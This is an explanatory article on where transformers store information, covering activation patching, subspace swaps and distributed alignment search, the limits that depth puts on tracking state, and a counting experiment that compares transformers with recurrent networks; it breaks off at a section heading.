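# Where transformers store information across layers: causal interventions on embeddings and hidden states

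## How a transformer holds information and how researchers intervene on it

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence, usually of text, and predicts what comes next. Most large language models are transformers. A tokeniser first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, which share a design but have different learned weights. After the last layer, it converts the last token's vector into a probability for each possible next token.

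A model has to work out things that the text does not state, such as which city a landmark is in or how many items a list has had so far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer trained networks, and they often ask where in the stack of layers a model stores such a variable. They mostly answer this by intervening, which means overwriting an internal vector while the model is running and looking at the final output. If the output changes as it should when the variable changes, they infer that the model stored the variable at that location.

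That inference is not fully secure. One kind of replacement can suggest that a variable is stored in the vectors the network starts from, while another kind gives no sign of it one layer later, even though the model answers correctly. Interpreting such results requires a fairly exact account of what the vectors are, what a replacement does to them, and what "stored" should mean.

### From a prompt to a prediction

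*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) uses the example prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in". If each word is one token, the prompt has five positions. At each position, the model looks up the token in a table of learned vectors and copies its row, which is the token's embedding. Some models then add a second vector that encodes the position, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes. Others add position information during the attention step or leave it out. The embedding of "Tower" therefore depends only on the token and, at most, its position, so it contains no information about "Eiffel".

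Write h(i, l) for the vector at position i after layer l, so that h(3, 0) is the embedding of "Tower". Each layer makes two additions to the vector. In notation adapted from Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, layer l computes

m(i, l) = h(i, l−1) + attention(h(1, l−1), …, h(i, l−1))

h(i, l) = m(i, l) + feedforward(m(i, l))

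Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. For position i, a head multiplies the vector there by a learned matrix to get a query. It multiplies the vectors at position i and every earlier position by two other learned matrices to get a key and a value for each. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of the head's dimension, and applies a softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive weights adding up to one. Its output is the weighted average of the values, multiplied by one more matrix. A head at "Tower" might put most of its weight on "Eiffel" and add information about which tower this is to the "Tower" vector. A head at "Eiffel" cannot add information from "Tower", because heads in a text-generating model have no access to later positions. During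 generation, the model stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache to avoid computing them again for every new token.

The feed-forward block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix W_in, applies a non-linear function g to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix W_out:

feedforward(m) = g(m W_in) W_out

Ferrando and colleagues report that this formula can be interpreted as a memory lookup. Each column of W_in matches some pattern in the incoming vector, and when that pattern is present, the block adds the corresponding row of W_out. Under this interpretation, the feed-forward weights could store the location of the Eiffel Tower.

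After the last layer, L, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by an unembedding matrix. This gives one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Only h(5, L) enters this step, so anything the model worked out at "Tower" must reach the position of "in" to affect the answer. (Modern models also rescale the vector before each block. Analysts usually fold most of that operation into the neighbouring weights.)

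Both blocks add to the vector rather than replacing it, so the hidden state at layer l is the embedding plus everything the blocks up to layer l have added at that position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. They treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries information between all layers. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) still opens its theory with this description.

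The additive form does not guarantee that information survives from layer to layer, although *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) draws that inference. Elhage and colleagues expect information to persist unless a later layer deletes it, and they report hints that some neurons and heads delete information by adding its negative. Information present in the embedding may therefore be gone a few layers later.

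Elhage and colleagues also point out that the residual stream has no privileged basis. Rotating the whole vector space, and every matrix that touches it to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. So there is no strong reason to expect each number in h(3, 1) to mean anything on its own. A variable may lie along a direction that mixes hundreds of these numbers, so an experimenter who swaps single numbers can miss it.

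### The grid of positions and layers

The vectors form a grid. For a model with two layers it looks like this:

| | The | Eiffel | Tower | is | in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | h(1, 2) | h(2, 2) | h(3, 2) | h(4, 2) | h(5, 2), gives the next token |
| Layer 1 | h(1, 1) | h(2, 1) | h(3, 1) | h(4, 1) | h(5, 1) |
| Layer 0 (embedding) | h(1, 0) | h(2, 0) | h(3, 0) | h(4, 0) | h(5, 0) |

Layer 0 is the embedding, and the hidden state at layer l is the output of layer l, after both its attention and MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that many of these experiments use, has twelve layers. Counting the embedding, it produces 13 vectors per token, so a five-token prompt produces 65 vectors of 768 numbers each. Changing one vector can affect only vectors in later layers, at the same token position or later ones.

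Publications number layers differently. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, counts blocks from zero and replaces the vector at the start of a block. Nanda's row 7 is therefore the hidden state at layer 7 in the numbering used here, but an attention head that Nanda places "in layer 7" is in the eighth block, which is layer 8 here. Grant, Goodman and McClelland (2025), in *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks*, use "layer 1 hidden states" for the vectors that leave the first layer, which matches the grid above. Being off by one row seldom matters much in a deep model, but it matters a great deal in a two-layer model, where one row separates embeddings that contain no information about other tokens from hidden states that already combine information across tokens.

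Some recent models no longer fit a two-dimensional grid. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of large language models, describes a change to the residual connections called manifold-constrained hyper-connections. In this design, each cell holds several parallel vectors, or streams, and learned matrices mix them from one layer to the next. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter model of this type with four streams. They note that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, and they had to patch each combination of layer and stream separately. Replacing one stream leaves three others that may still carry the original information.

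### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector during a run and measures the effect on the output. When the new vector comes from another run, the patch is called a transplant. Zhang and Nanda pair the Eiffel Tower prompt with "The Colosseum is in". Assuming "Colosseum" takes up two tokens, so that the positions line up, the procedure is as follows.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its vectors. This is the source run, and the model answers "Paris".
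2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in" and record the output. This is the target run, and the model answers "Rome".
3. Run the second prompt again. When the computation reaches the chosen cell, say position 3 at layer 6, overwrite the vector there with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run as usual.
4. Compare the output with those of the two unpatched runs.

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for every cell maps where in the grid a transplant moves the answer from Rome towards Paris.

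A common measure is the logit difference, LD = logit("Paris") − logit("Rome"). Researchers usually normalise it:

score = (LD_patched − LD_target) / (LD_source − LD_target)

A score of 0 means the patch left the target run's logit difference unchanged, and a score of 1 means the patch raised it to the source run's value. If the logit difference is +4 in the source run, −2 in the target run and +2.5 after the patch, the score is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75.

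Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than the alternatives. Components that favour city names in general raise both logits, so their effect cancels out. The logit difference is also close to a linear function of the residual stream, while probability is not. Adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started. Their main worry is a patch that only damages the model. In the example above, a vector that removed the preference for either city would bring the logit difference to 0 and give a score of 0.33, even if it carried no information about Paris. Looking at the two logits separately reveals this problem.

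The direction of the transplant also affects what it tests. Putting a vector from a run with the right answer into a corrupted run tests whether that vector is sufficient to restore the answer. Putting a vector from the corrupted run into the good one tests whether the original vector was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with logic gates. If a later component needs both A and B, corrupting A alone breaks the answer, but restoring A alone doesn't fix it. If either A or B is enough, restoring A fixes the answer, but corrupting A alone has no effect. A transplant with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a cell is irrelevant, at least until researchers have tried the other direction.

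Patching also cannot reveal anything about what the two prompts have in common. Both prompts here call for a place name, so patching between them will not show where the model determines that the next word should be a place.

Some patching doesn't need a second prompt. Researchers can add random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, then find which saved vectors undo the effect. In ablation, they overwrite a vector with zeros or with its average over many texts to see whether the model needed anything in it. In transplanting, they insert a vector from a real run so that one property changes and the rest stay the same. Zhang and Nanda found that adding noise and replacing tokens can identify different components for the same behaviour. They suspect that noise pushes the model into states it never enters in ordinary use.

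### Swapping part of a vector

Transplanting a whole vector moves everything in it. The vector at "Tower" may carry the identity of the landmark together with its grammatical role and much else, and an experimenter who wants to move only one of these needs a subspace swap. Grant and colleagues write it as

h_new = Q⁻¹((1 − D) Q h_target + D Q h_source)

Q is a rotation of the vector space, D is a diagonal matrix of zeros and ones that selects some of the rotated coordinates, and 1 is the identity matrix. The formula rotates both vectors, takes the selected coordinates from the source and the rest from the target, and rotates the result back. If D selects every coordinate, h_new equals h_source, which is an ordinary whole-vector transplant. If Q is the identity and D selects one coordinate, the swap replaces a single neuron.

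Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give a two-dimensional case that one can check by hand. A tiny network takes two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden vector is the input rotated by 20 degrees:

h1 = 0.94 x1 − 0.34 x2

h2 = 0.34 x1 + 0.94 x2

The output is h1 + h2 − 1.8, and a positive number means "true". The hypothesis is that the hidden vector holds a separate copy of each input. If the target is (0, 1) and the source is (1, 1), a swap that moves only the first input from the source to the target should make the network behave as if it had received (1, 1) and output "true".

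| Run | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| Source (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |
| Target with h1 from the source | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | false |
| Target after a swap in rotated coordinates | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Swapping the raw number h1 fails because each hidden number is a blend of both inputs. The hidden state does contain a separate copy of each input, but in a basis that no single neuron lines up with. Let Q be the rotation that undoes the 20-degree turn. It maps the target vector to (0, 1) and the source vector to (1, 1). Replacing the target's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), and Q⁻¹ turns that into (0.60, 1.28), for which the network outputs "true".

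### Finding the rotation

The right rotation follows from the weights in this example, but nobody knows it in advance for a trained transformer. In the same paper, Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to search for it. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as activation patching in a transformed basis.

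The method needs a hypothesis in the form of a small program with named variables. For example, if a network sees some items, then a signal, and must respond with one token per item, the hypothesised program could keep a count of the items. Researchers then choose a target sequence that has shown three items and a source sequence that has shown seven. If they replace the target's count of three with the source's count of seven and the signal comes next, the program produces seven responses and stops. This is the counterfactual behaviour, which Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, defines as what would have happened had one variable been different and everything else the same.

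DAS uses that behaviour as a training label. It performs the swap in the network with the current Q, compares the network's predictions with the seven responses, and adjusts Q to reduce the error. The network's weights stay fixed. Q must stay orthogonal, so it can rotate or reflect the space but not stretch it. The experimenter sets the number of swapped coordinates by hand. Grant and colleagues, for instance, tried 16 coordinates and half the vector, and kept the better result. Boundless DAS, a later variant from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), also learns the mask, so this search is unnecessary.

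The score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), is the share of interventions after which the network does what the program predicts. Grant and colleagues trained each rotation on 10,000 interventions and used another 1,000 for validation and testing. They counted a trial as correct only if every token that the program determines was right, so producing six responses where the program gives seven was a failure.

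An IIA is hard to interpret without a baseline. The two-input network above allows sixteen pairings of target and source. With the correct rotation, swapping the first input gives the predicted answer in all sixteen, an IIA of 100%. Swapping the raw number h1, which is the wrong thing to swap, still gives the predicted answer in fifteen, or 94%. That score is high because the answer should change in only four of the pairings, so even an intervention that did nothing would score 75%. Training Q might also contribute to a high score, a separate problem discussed later with the layer-by-layer searches.

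### Four meanings of "stored"

Researchers say that a model "stores" something in at least four senses, and results that seem to conflict sometimes concern different ones.

A transformer can store information in its weights. If it has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that association is stored in its weight matrices, which are the same for every prompt. Patching a vector does not change these matrices. If a patch at position 3 changes the answer from "Rome" to "Paris", it shows that later layers get the landmark or its city from that vector, but not which matrix supplied the association.

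A variable can also be present in a vector in the weak sense that the vector differs whenever the variable does, so some function, however complicated, could recover it. The five embeddings and their order together determine everything the model will compute about the prompt, including the answer, so every variable is already present in this sense at layer 0.

A stricter condition is that the variable is decodable. To test this, researchers train a separate classifier, called a probe, to predict the variable from the vector. They usually keep the probe simple so that it cannot do much computation itself. A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) constructed a network in which a probe finds information that plays no causal role. The same thing happens if we add a third number to the two-input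 network above, make it an exact copy of x1, and give it a weight of zero in the output. A probe would recover x1 perfectly from that number, but replacing the number would not change the output.

Finally, later computation can use the information. Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate a test for this with a network that computes x + y + z. To check whether one internal vector holds x + y, a researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 3), where the answer is 6, and replaces that vector with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). If the vector holds x + y, the network should now output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. A match on one pair of inputs is weak evidence, because a vector that held y + z would also give 12 here, from 1 + 5 + 6. The test therefore requires agreement on every pair of inputs.

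Interventions on activations test only whether the model uses the information in a vector. When transplanting a vector doesn't change the answer, the variable may still be present in that vector, and even decodable from it, while the model gets it from elsewhere, for example by recomputing it from the earlier tokens.

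## What the architecture alone implies about interventions at each layer

Some patching results follow from the order in which a transformer computes its vectors. A network with random weights would give the same results, so they aren't evidence of what a particular model has learned, although they can look like it.

In a patched run, vectors that don't depend on a patched cell keep their values from the target run. This follows from the formal definition in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026), and the implications in this section all rest on it.

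### Replacing an embedding

Replacing a token's embedding is equivalent to editing the prompt, because the token affects the network only through its embedding. If an experimenter replaces the embedding of "Eiffel" in "The Eiffel Tower is in" with the embedding of "Leaning", every later vector at every position will be the same as if the prompt had been "The Leaning Tower is in".

A successful swap at layer 0 shows that the answer depends on that token, which the experimenter could also learn by changing the token in the text. It cannot show that the model stores a computed variable there. In a list that repeats the word "apple", the seventh "apple" has the same embedding as the first, so the embedding can't hold the number of apples so far.

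Models that add a position vector to the embedding complicate this. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, write the sum as

h(i, 0) = E(w_i) + π(i)

where E(w_i) is the token's vector and π(i) is the position's. If the source and target tokens are at the same position, π(i) is the same in both and the equivalence still holds. If the experimenter moves an embedding from position 7 to position 3, it brings π(7) with it. The network then has no vector marked as position 3, which no prompt could produce. A model that counts partly by reading positions might change its answer for that reason alone. To avoid this, the experimenter can build the new vector as E(new token) + π(3).

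Many recent models use rotary position encoding, which doesn't have this problem. Inside the attention step, it rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the index of the slot the vector is in, and it leaves the values alone (formulas in Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*). A transplanted embedding therefore takes on the position of its new slot. The same is true of models with no position encoding.

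Replacing an embedding is equivalent to editing the prompt only if the replacement is also made everywhere the network uses that embedding. In some experiments, Grant and colleagues changed only the copy that the first layer turns into keys and values. The query and the residual stream at that position still came from the original token. Later positions therefore attended to the new token in layer 1, but to a vector built on the original token in layer 2. No edit to the prompt corresponds to this. A subspace swap at layer 0 may not correspond to a prompt edit either, because the blended vector need not match any token in the vocabulary.

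### Replacing a whole layer

Layer l+1 receives only the vectors at layer l. If an experimenter replaces all of them with the source run's vectors, the remaining computation and the next-token prediction are the same as in the source run.

Qasim and colleagues checked this on SmolLM2-135M, a language model with 30 layers. They ran "What is the capital of Australia?" as the source and "What language is spoken in France?" as the target, and replaced the target's whole residual stream with the source's at one layer at a time. The model answered "Canberra" every time. The KL divergence between the patched and source predictions, which is zero only when two distributions are identical, was exactly zero at all 30 layers, and also at all 24 layers of Qwen2.5-0.5B.

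Replacing all the hidden states at one layer with those from another run makes the model produce the other run's output, because the residual stream is a complete record of the computation at every depth. An untrained network would give the same result. Since the swap works equally well at every layer, it can't show where the model works out, for example, the capital of Australia, or whether it has done so by layer 5. A swap can localise a variable only if it leaves some of the layer in place.

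Swapping in a whole layer from the source run guarantees the source's output only for the next token. Suppose a 30-layer model is given a target prompt about France, and all of layer 20's output is replaced with that from a source prompt about Australia. Layers 1 to 20 have already cached keys and values computed from the target prompt, while layers 21 to 30 compute theirs from the source's vectors. This mixture persists because, as *Curved Inference* (2025) explains, a model doesn't update earlier positions during generation. The token after "Canberra" therefore passes through twenty layers that attend to the question about France and then ten that attend to the one about Australia, so the continuation may match neither run.

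A swap at layer 0 replaces the whole key-value cache, so the model continues as the source run would. A swap after the last layer changes one prediction and leaves the cache as it was. The choice of layer therefore affects experiments that score a whole generated sequence in a way that it doesn't affect single-token experiments.

### Replacing one hidden state

Swapping a single vector h(i, l) can affect other positions only through the attention in layers after l. The swap doesn't change the information that layers 1 to l already copied from position i to other positions, which came from the target run.

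A small example shows how this affects a patching score. A two-layer network reads a prompt of three tokens (a number, a comma and a question mark) and should repeat the number. The source prompt starts with 10 and the target prompt with 2. Each vector has two coordinates, one for the token's own number and one for the answer. The embedding of "10" is (10, 0), and the embeddings of the comma and the question mark are both (0, 0). The output is the answer coordinate at position 3 after layer 2.

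Now consider three versions of the network, which differ only in when a head at position 3 reads the number at position 1:

- **Late copy:** layer 2 adds the whole number to the answer coordinate.
- **Split copy:** layer 1 adds half the number, and layer 2 adds the other half.
- **Early copy:** layer 1 adds the whole number. The number also stays at position 1, where nothing reads it again.

All three give the right answer on every prompt. The table lists the output after swapping one vector from the source run into the target run, with the normalised score in brackets.

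| Swapped vector | Late copy | Split copy | Early copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| h(1, 0) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |
| h(1, 1) | 10 (1) | 6 (0.5) | 2 (0) |
| h(1, 2) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |
| h(3, 0) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) | 2 (0) |
| h(3, 1) | 2 (0) | 6 (0.5) | 10 (1) |
| h(3, 2) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) | 10 (1) |

Swaps at the comma never change anything. In the second row, layer 1 has already added half of 2 before the swap, and layer 2 then adds half of 10. This gives 1 + 5 = 6, and (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5.

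In the source run, h(1, 1) is (10, 0) in all three networks, but it scores 1, 0.5 or 0 depending on what layer 2 does with it. The score therefore measures how much information the later layers still take from a vector, not how much the vector contains.

Running the transplant the other way doesn't help here. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend distinguishing the two directions because a vector can be necessary without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, but h(1, 1) in the early-copy network is neither. Putting the vector from the run with 2 into the run with 10 leaves the output at 10.

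The scores in each layer add up to 1 because swapping the whole layer must score 1 and, in this linear network, the effects of separate swaps add. Real networks are not linear. Suppose the split-copy network had to answer "large" for totals above 7 and "small" otherwise. Swapping either h(1, 1) or h(3, 1) alone gives 6, which is "small", but swapping both gives "large". An experimenter who swapped one vector at a time and counted changed answers would find no effect at layer 1, although all the information passes through it.

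The architecture fixes the first and last rows for each position, so they are the same in all three networks. After the last layer, no attention remains, so a swap at the final position must score 1 and a swap anywhere else must score 0. At layer 0, a swap at the final position must score 0 if both prompts end in the same token. If the prompts differ only at an early token, the effect in the patching map must therefore start at that token and end at the last one. Experiments are needed to show where the information moves to the final position, how sharp the transition is, and whether the information passes through other positions on the way.

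### Does a cumulative state need one layer per update?

The same reasoning bears on what kind of algorithm a transformer can run. Suppose a model keeps a running count. Write s(t) for the count after token t, and x(t) for the token itself. A cumulative state follows the rule

s(t) = g(s(t−1), x(t))

so each new state depends on the previous state and the current token. Recurrent networks work this way, with one vector that they update at every step. Grant and colleagues argue that a transformer can do so at most once per layer. Their argument has four premises:

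1. Only attention moves information between positions, so the argument can leave out the feed-forward blocks.
2. Attention in layer l reads the vectors from layer l−1. It can't read a state that another position is computing in the same layer.
3. The initial state s(0) is available in the embedding at position 0.
4. A layer can produce s(m+1) only if s(m) already exists in the layer below.

Layer 1 can then produce s(1), layer 2 can produce s(2), and s(t) takes t layers. Grant and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on a task with up to 20 items to count. They conclude that these models can't use a cumulative state and must recompute the answer from the earlier tokens at each step.

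The first two premises hold for any standard transformer, and the third affects the total by one layer at most. The argument depends mainly on the fourth, which the formal proof in the paper's appendix doesn't establish. The theorem assumes that position i holds s(i) exactly when at least i layers have run, which is nearly the conclusion. The induction then relies on the claim that information can't cross more than one new position per layer. This is false for attention in general, since a head at position 20 can read position 1 directly. The proof does show that every update requires a layer if each state can come only from the state before it.

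Counting doesn't meet that condition, as Grant and colleagues themselves show. In a simplified version of their task, the model receives some D tokens and must produce the same number of R tokens before it stops. Suppose one attention head weights every token equally, and each D has the value +1 and each R the value −1. After D D D R, the head's output is (3 − 1) / 4 = 0.5. After D D D R R R, it is 0, and the model should stop. Softmax turns the sum into an average, but the average is zero exactly when the sum is. One layer is therefore enough for any length, at least with unlimited numerical precision.

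This sum also complicates the distinction between keeping a cumulative state and recomputing it. After layer 1, the vector at position t holds the difference between the two counts divided by the length, which summarizes the sequence so far even though the model recomputed it from the tokens. In principle, a head in layer 2 at position t+1 could read that summary and update it by one step. Two layers therefore rule out a long chain of updates, but the model could still update the previous position's summary once.

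Only an experiment can show whether a trained two-layer model passes a count from one position to the next, but the architecture determines where to look. Grant and colleagues point out that the vectors after layer 1 are the last that other positions can read, so the passed count has to be in them. To detect it by swapping one of these vectors, the experimenter has to look at predictions from later positions, because the position that receives the swapped vector also uses it for its own output.

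### Combining updates in groups

Addition is an easy case because the order of the tokens doesn't matter. For many other updates it does. If each token is an instruction to rearrange some objects, for example, changing the order of the instructions can change the result. The model still doesn't have to apply them one at a time. It can combine instructions 1 and 2 into a single rearrangement while it combines 3 and 4 into another, and then combine the two results.

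Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, call this the associative algorithm. At each layer, every position combines its own block of instructions with the block just before it, so the block doubles in length. After layer 1 the vector at position 8 covers instructions 7 and 8, after layer 2 it covers 5 to 8, and after layer 3 it covers all eight. Until the block reaches the start of the sequence, the vector contains the overall effect of the last few instructions on any starting arrangement of the objects, not the current arrangement. An experimenter who looks only for the current arrangement could miss this information.

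Each algorithm predicts a different patching pattern. Suppose the source and target sequences each have eight tokens and differ only in the first, and the model answers at position 8. The table lists the position where swapping one vector has the same effect on the answer as swapping the first token.

| Layer | One update per layer | Doubling blocks | One-layer sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
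| 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 7 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Li and colleagues derive the corresponding patterns for swapping a whole prefix, meaning every position from the first up to some cutoff. If the model makes one update per layer, the shortest prefix whose swap changes the answer grows by one position per layer. If the model works in blocks that double in size at each layer, that prefix grows exponentially. If it uses a method that needs only a fixed number of layers, the prefix jumps to the full sequence. The permutation experiments test which of these patterns trained models show.

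### How much depth a state requires

Merrill and Sabharwal prove that doubling works for every regular language. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with finitely many states can recognise, such as strings with an even number of 1s. They construct a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers for strings of length n, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 32 layers this reaches strings of 64 tokens, and with 80 layers it reaches 262,144. (Their introduction gives 107 tokens for 32 layers, which fits the formula only without the rounding.) One update per layer would stop at 32 and 80.

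According to *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (2026), a fixed number of layers can express all the "solvable" regular languages, a class defined by the algebra of their updates. This class includes tracking rearrangements of three objects, but not of five. For non-solvable languages, depth probably has to grow with input length. This depends on a common assumption in complexity theory, TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, that circuits of fixed depth can't do everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can.

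These results concern what a transformer could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore trained models with 6 to 24 layers to track rearrangements of five objects, and measured the longest sequence on which each depth reached 95% accuracy. Doubling the length required about 4.8 more layers, close to the 4 in their construction. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) takes this as a sign that logarithmic depth may be necessary in training as well.

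Expressive power is less useful for predicting which solutions generalise to longer inputs. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory* gives the example of two similar-looking languages, one built by repeating "ab" and "bbaa" and the other by repeating "ab" and "aabb". Transformers may generalise to longer strings on one but not the other, and earlier theory doesn't explain why.

Grouping also has limits. It requires a compact description of what a block of updates does to any starting state. A machine with finitely many states always has one, because a finite table can list where each state ends up. Merrill and Sabharwal note that the situation is unclear for products of matrices with unrestricted entries. For some problems, such as evaluating an arbitrary logic circuit, logarithmic depth is not enough unless another standard assumption fails. The premise that a state can come only from the previous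 state may be fair for tasks like these, but not for counting.

### Why the state moves up the layers

*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) starts from the same update rule and reaches a similar limit. If s(t) depends on s(t−1), it has to be in a deeper layer than s(t−1), so each new token pushes the state further up until the model runs out of layers. The paper treats this as the general case but acknowledges exceptions. Some updates collapse into a single function of all the inputs. For example, a transformer can compute parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of 1s) by combining pairs, then fours, and so on, which takes log₂ n layers for a string of length n. A model can also split its state into parts, such as the separate locations of two people, so that an update to one doesn't have to wait for an update to the other.

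Mozer and colleagues also point out that shallow layers at later positions can't use a state that the model has formed in a deep layer, a problem that arises well before the model runs out of layers. In their example, Fred takes out a fishing pole and drives to the bank. Suppose the model settles on "river bank" in layer 6 at the word "bank". At later words, layer 7 is the first that can read that interpretation. When a user asks whether Fred will find an ATM there, the shallow layers may already have linked "bank" with "ATM", and the answer may follow that link. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, made this mistake in 2025, though they say newer models are much less prone to it.

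Patching the vector at "bank" after layer 6 could also leave the answer unchanged, even though the vector holds the correct meaning. The interpretation has not yet reached any other position, and the later words may determine the answer without it. In the early-copy network, by contrast, the swap failed because an earlier layer had already copied the information to another position.

Running the same layers several times adds depth but doesn't remove the limit on how many dependent updates a model can make. Mozer and colleagues point out that a looped model still processes all positions in parallel, so each dependent update must happen deeper in the computation than the one before, and a long enough sequence of updates will exceed any fixed number of loops. Feeding a deep result back to a shallow layer removes the limit, and ordinary models can do this by writing the result down. If a model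 writes "7 so far", the count re-enters the network as the embedding of "7", so a swap at layer 0 can replace the count itself.

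## Transformers that count: swaps at the embeddings and after the first layer

A transformer with two layers can add up 20 tokens, but it has too few layers to pass a count along them one step at a time. To find out what trained networks do, Grant and colleagues trained transformers and recurrent networks on the same counting task and tried to move a count from one sequence into another. This nearly always worked in the recurrent networks and nearly always failed in the transformers, although the transformers did the task just as well. The variable the researchers could move in the transformers was in the embeddings, and it only determined whether a token adds to the count or subtracts from it.

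### The task and the networks

A sequence starts with a marker, BOS, followed by 1 to 20 items and a trigger token, T. The network must then produce one response token, R, for each item, and finish with an end token, EOS. With two items, each written as D, the whole sequence is BOS D D T R R EOS. In the main version, Multi-Object, each item is one of three tokens picked at random. Psychologists have given a similar task to people whose language lacks number words. The task suits an experiment on networks because no token stands for a number, so the network is never given the count during training. Grant and colleagues left sequences with 4, 9, 14 and 17 items out of training and used them to check that the networks generalised.

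T is always exactly halfway between BOS and EOS in this version, so a transformer could stop in the right place by comparing distances instead of counting. The researchers therefore trained a second set of transformers on a variable-length version, in which each token before the trigger has a 20% chance of being a "void" token, V, that doesn't count. A sequence with two items might be BOS V D V V D T R R EOS.

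The transformers had two layers with one attention head each, and vectors of 128 numbers. Some used rotary position encoding and some had no position encoding. The recurrent networks were GRUs and LSTMs, two standard designs. The analysis included only networks that got more than 99% of sequences right.

### Count and Input Value

The researchers compared the networks with three small programs. The first, Up-Down, keeps one variable called Count, which goes up by one for each item and down by one for each response. It stops when Count reaches zero. The second, Up-Up, keeps separate counts of items and responses and stops when they are equal. The third keeps no count between steps. It gives every token an Input Value, +1 for an item and −1 for a response, and adds up all the values again at each step.

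All three programs produce the same sequences, so only an intervention can distinguish them. Suppose the target sequence so far contains three items and one response, so Count is 2. If the researchers replace that Count with a 5 from another sequence, Up-Down will produce five more responses instead of two. If they instead replace the Input Value of the last response with that of an item, the −1 becomes +1 and the sum rises from 2 to 4, so the third program will produce four more responses.

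They used DAS to search for each variable. In the transformers, they looked for Count in the layer 1 hidden states and for Input Value in the embeddings. The last column below gives the approximate score a swap would get if it changed nothing, which depends on how they sampled the pairs.

| Network | Variable | Where | IIA, Multi-Object | IIA, with void tokens | No-effect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
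| GRU | Count | recurrent state | 0.946 | – | 0.08 |
| LSTM | Count | recurrent state | 0.993 | – | 0.08 |
| Transformer, rotary | Count | after layer 1 | 0.127 | 0.124 | 0.08 |
| Transformer, no position encoding | Count | after layer 1 | 0.111 | 0.110 | 0.08 |
| Transformer, rotary | Input Value | embedding | 0.800 | 0.935 | 0.5 |
| Transformer, no position encoding | Input Value | embedding | 0.882 | 0.982 | 0.5 |

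In the paper's table, the void-token results are headed "Same-Object", the name of a version in which items and responses are the same token. That must be a mistake, because the text gives 0.935 as the void-token result, and every transformer without position encoding fell short of 99% on the Same-Object task. Also, if items and responses had the same embedding, it couldn't distinguish +1 from −1.

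Swaps that have no effect still score above zero, which makes the contrast less stark. Items and responses are equally common, so the source and target have the same Input Value in about half of all pairs, and a swap that changes nothing scores about 0.50. A score of 0.80 therefore means that the swap worked in at least 60% of the trials where it should have changed something. With void tokens, the figure is at least 87%. For Count, the source and target match by chance in only about 8% of pairs, so scores of 0.11 to 0.13 are barely above the no-effect score.

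Grant and colleagues attribute the lower score on the original task to position. Models that could partly rely on T's position would depend less on the sum, and void tokens prevent this. This is plausible, but the score rises nearly as much in models without position encoding, from 0.88 to 0.98. Those models may also have used position, because a head that weights all earlier tokens equally gives BOS a weight of one over the sequence length, from which the model can infer the length.

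The recurrent networks fit Up-Down much better than Up-Up, whose item count scored only 0.48 in GRUs and 0.54 in LSTMs. Their Count was also somewhat graded. Swaps failed more often when the numbers were large or far apart, possibly because small numbers are more common in training. In one LSTM with 20 neurons, two neurons closely tracked the count, but transferring both gave an IIA of only 0.40. On the Same-Object task, a rotation was enough to locate Count in the LSTMs (0.96) but not in the GRUs (0.37), which needed a more flexible linear map.

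A high score for Count is easier to get in a recurrent network than in a transformer. Everything a GRU retains about the past is in the one vector that the experimenter edits, so changing that vector can alter every later output. In a transformer, later positions can still read the original items.

### Swapping the whole vector after layer 1

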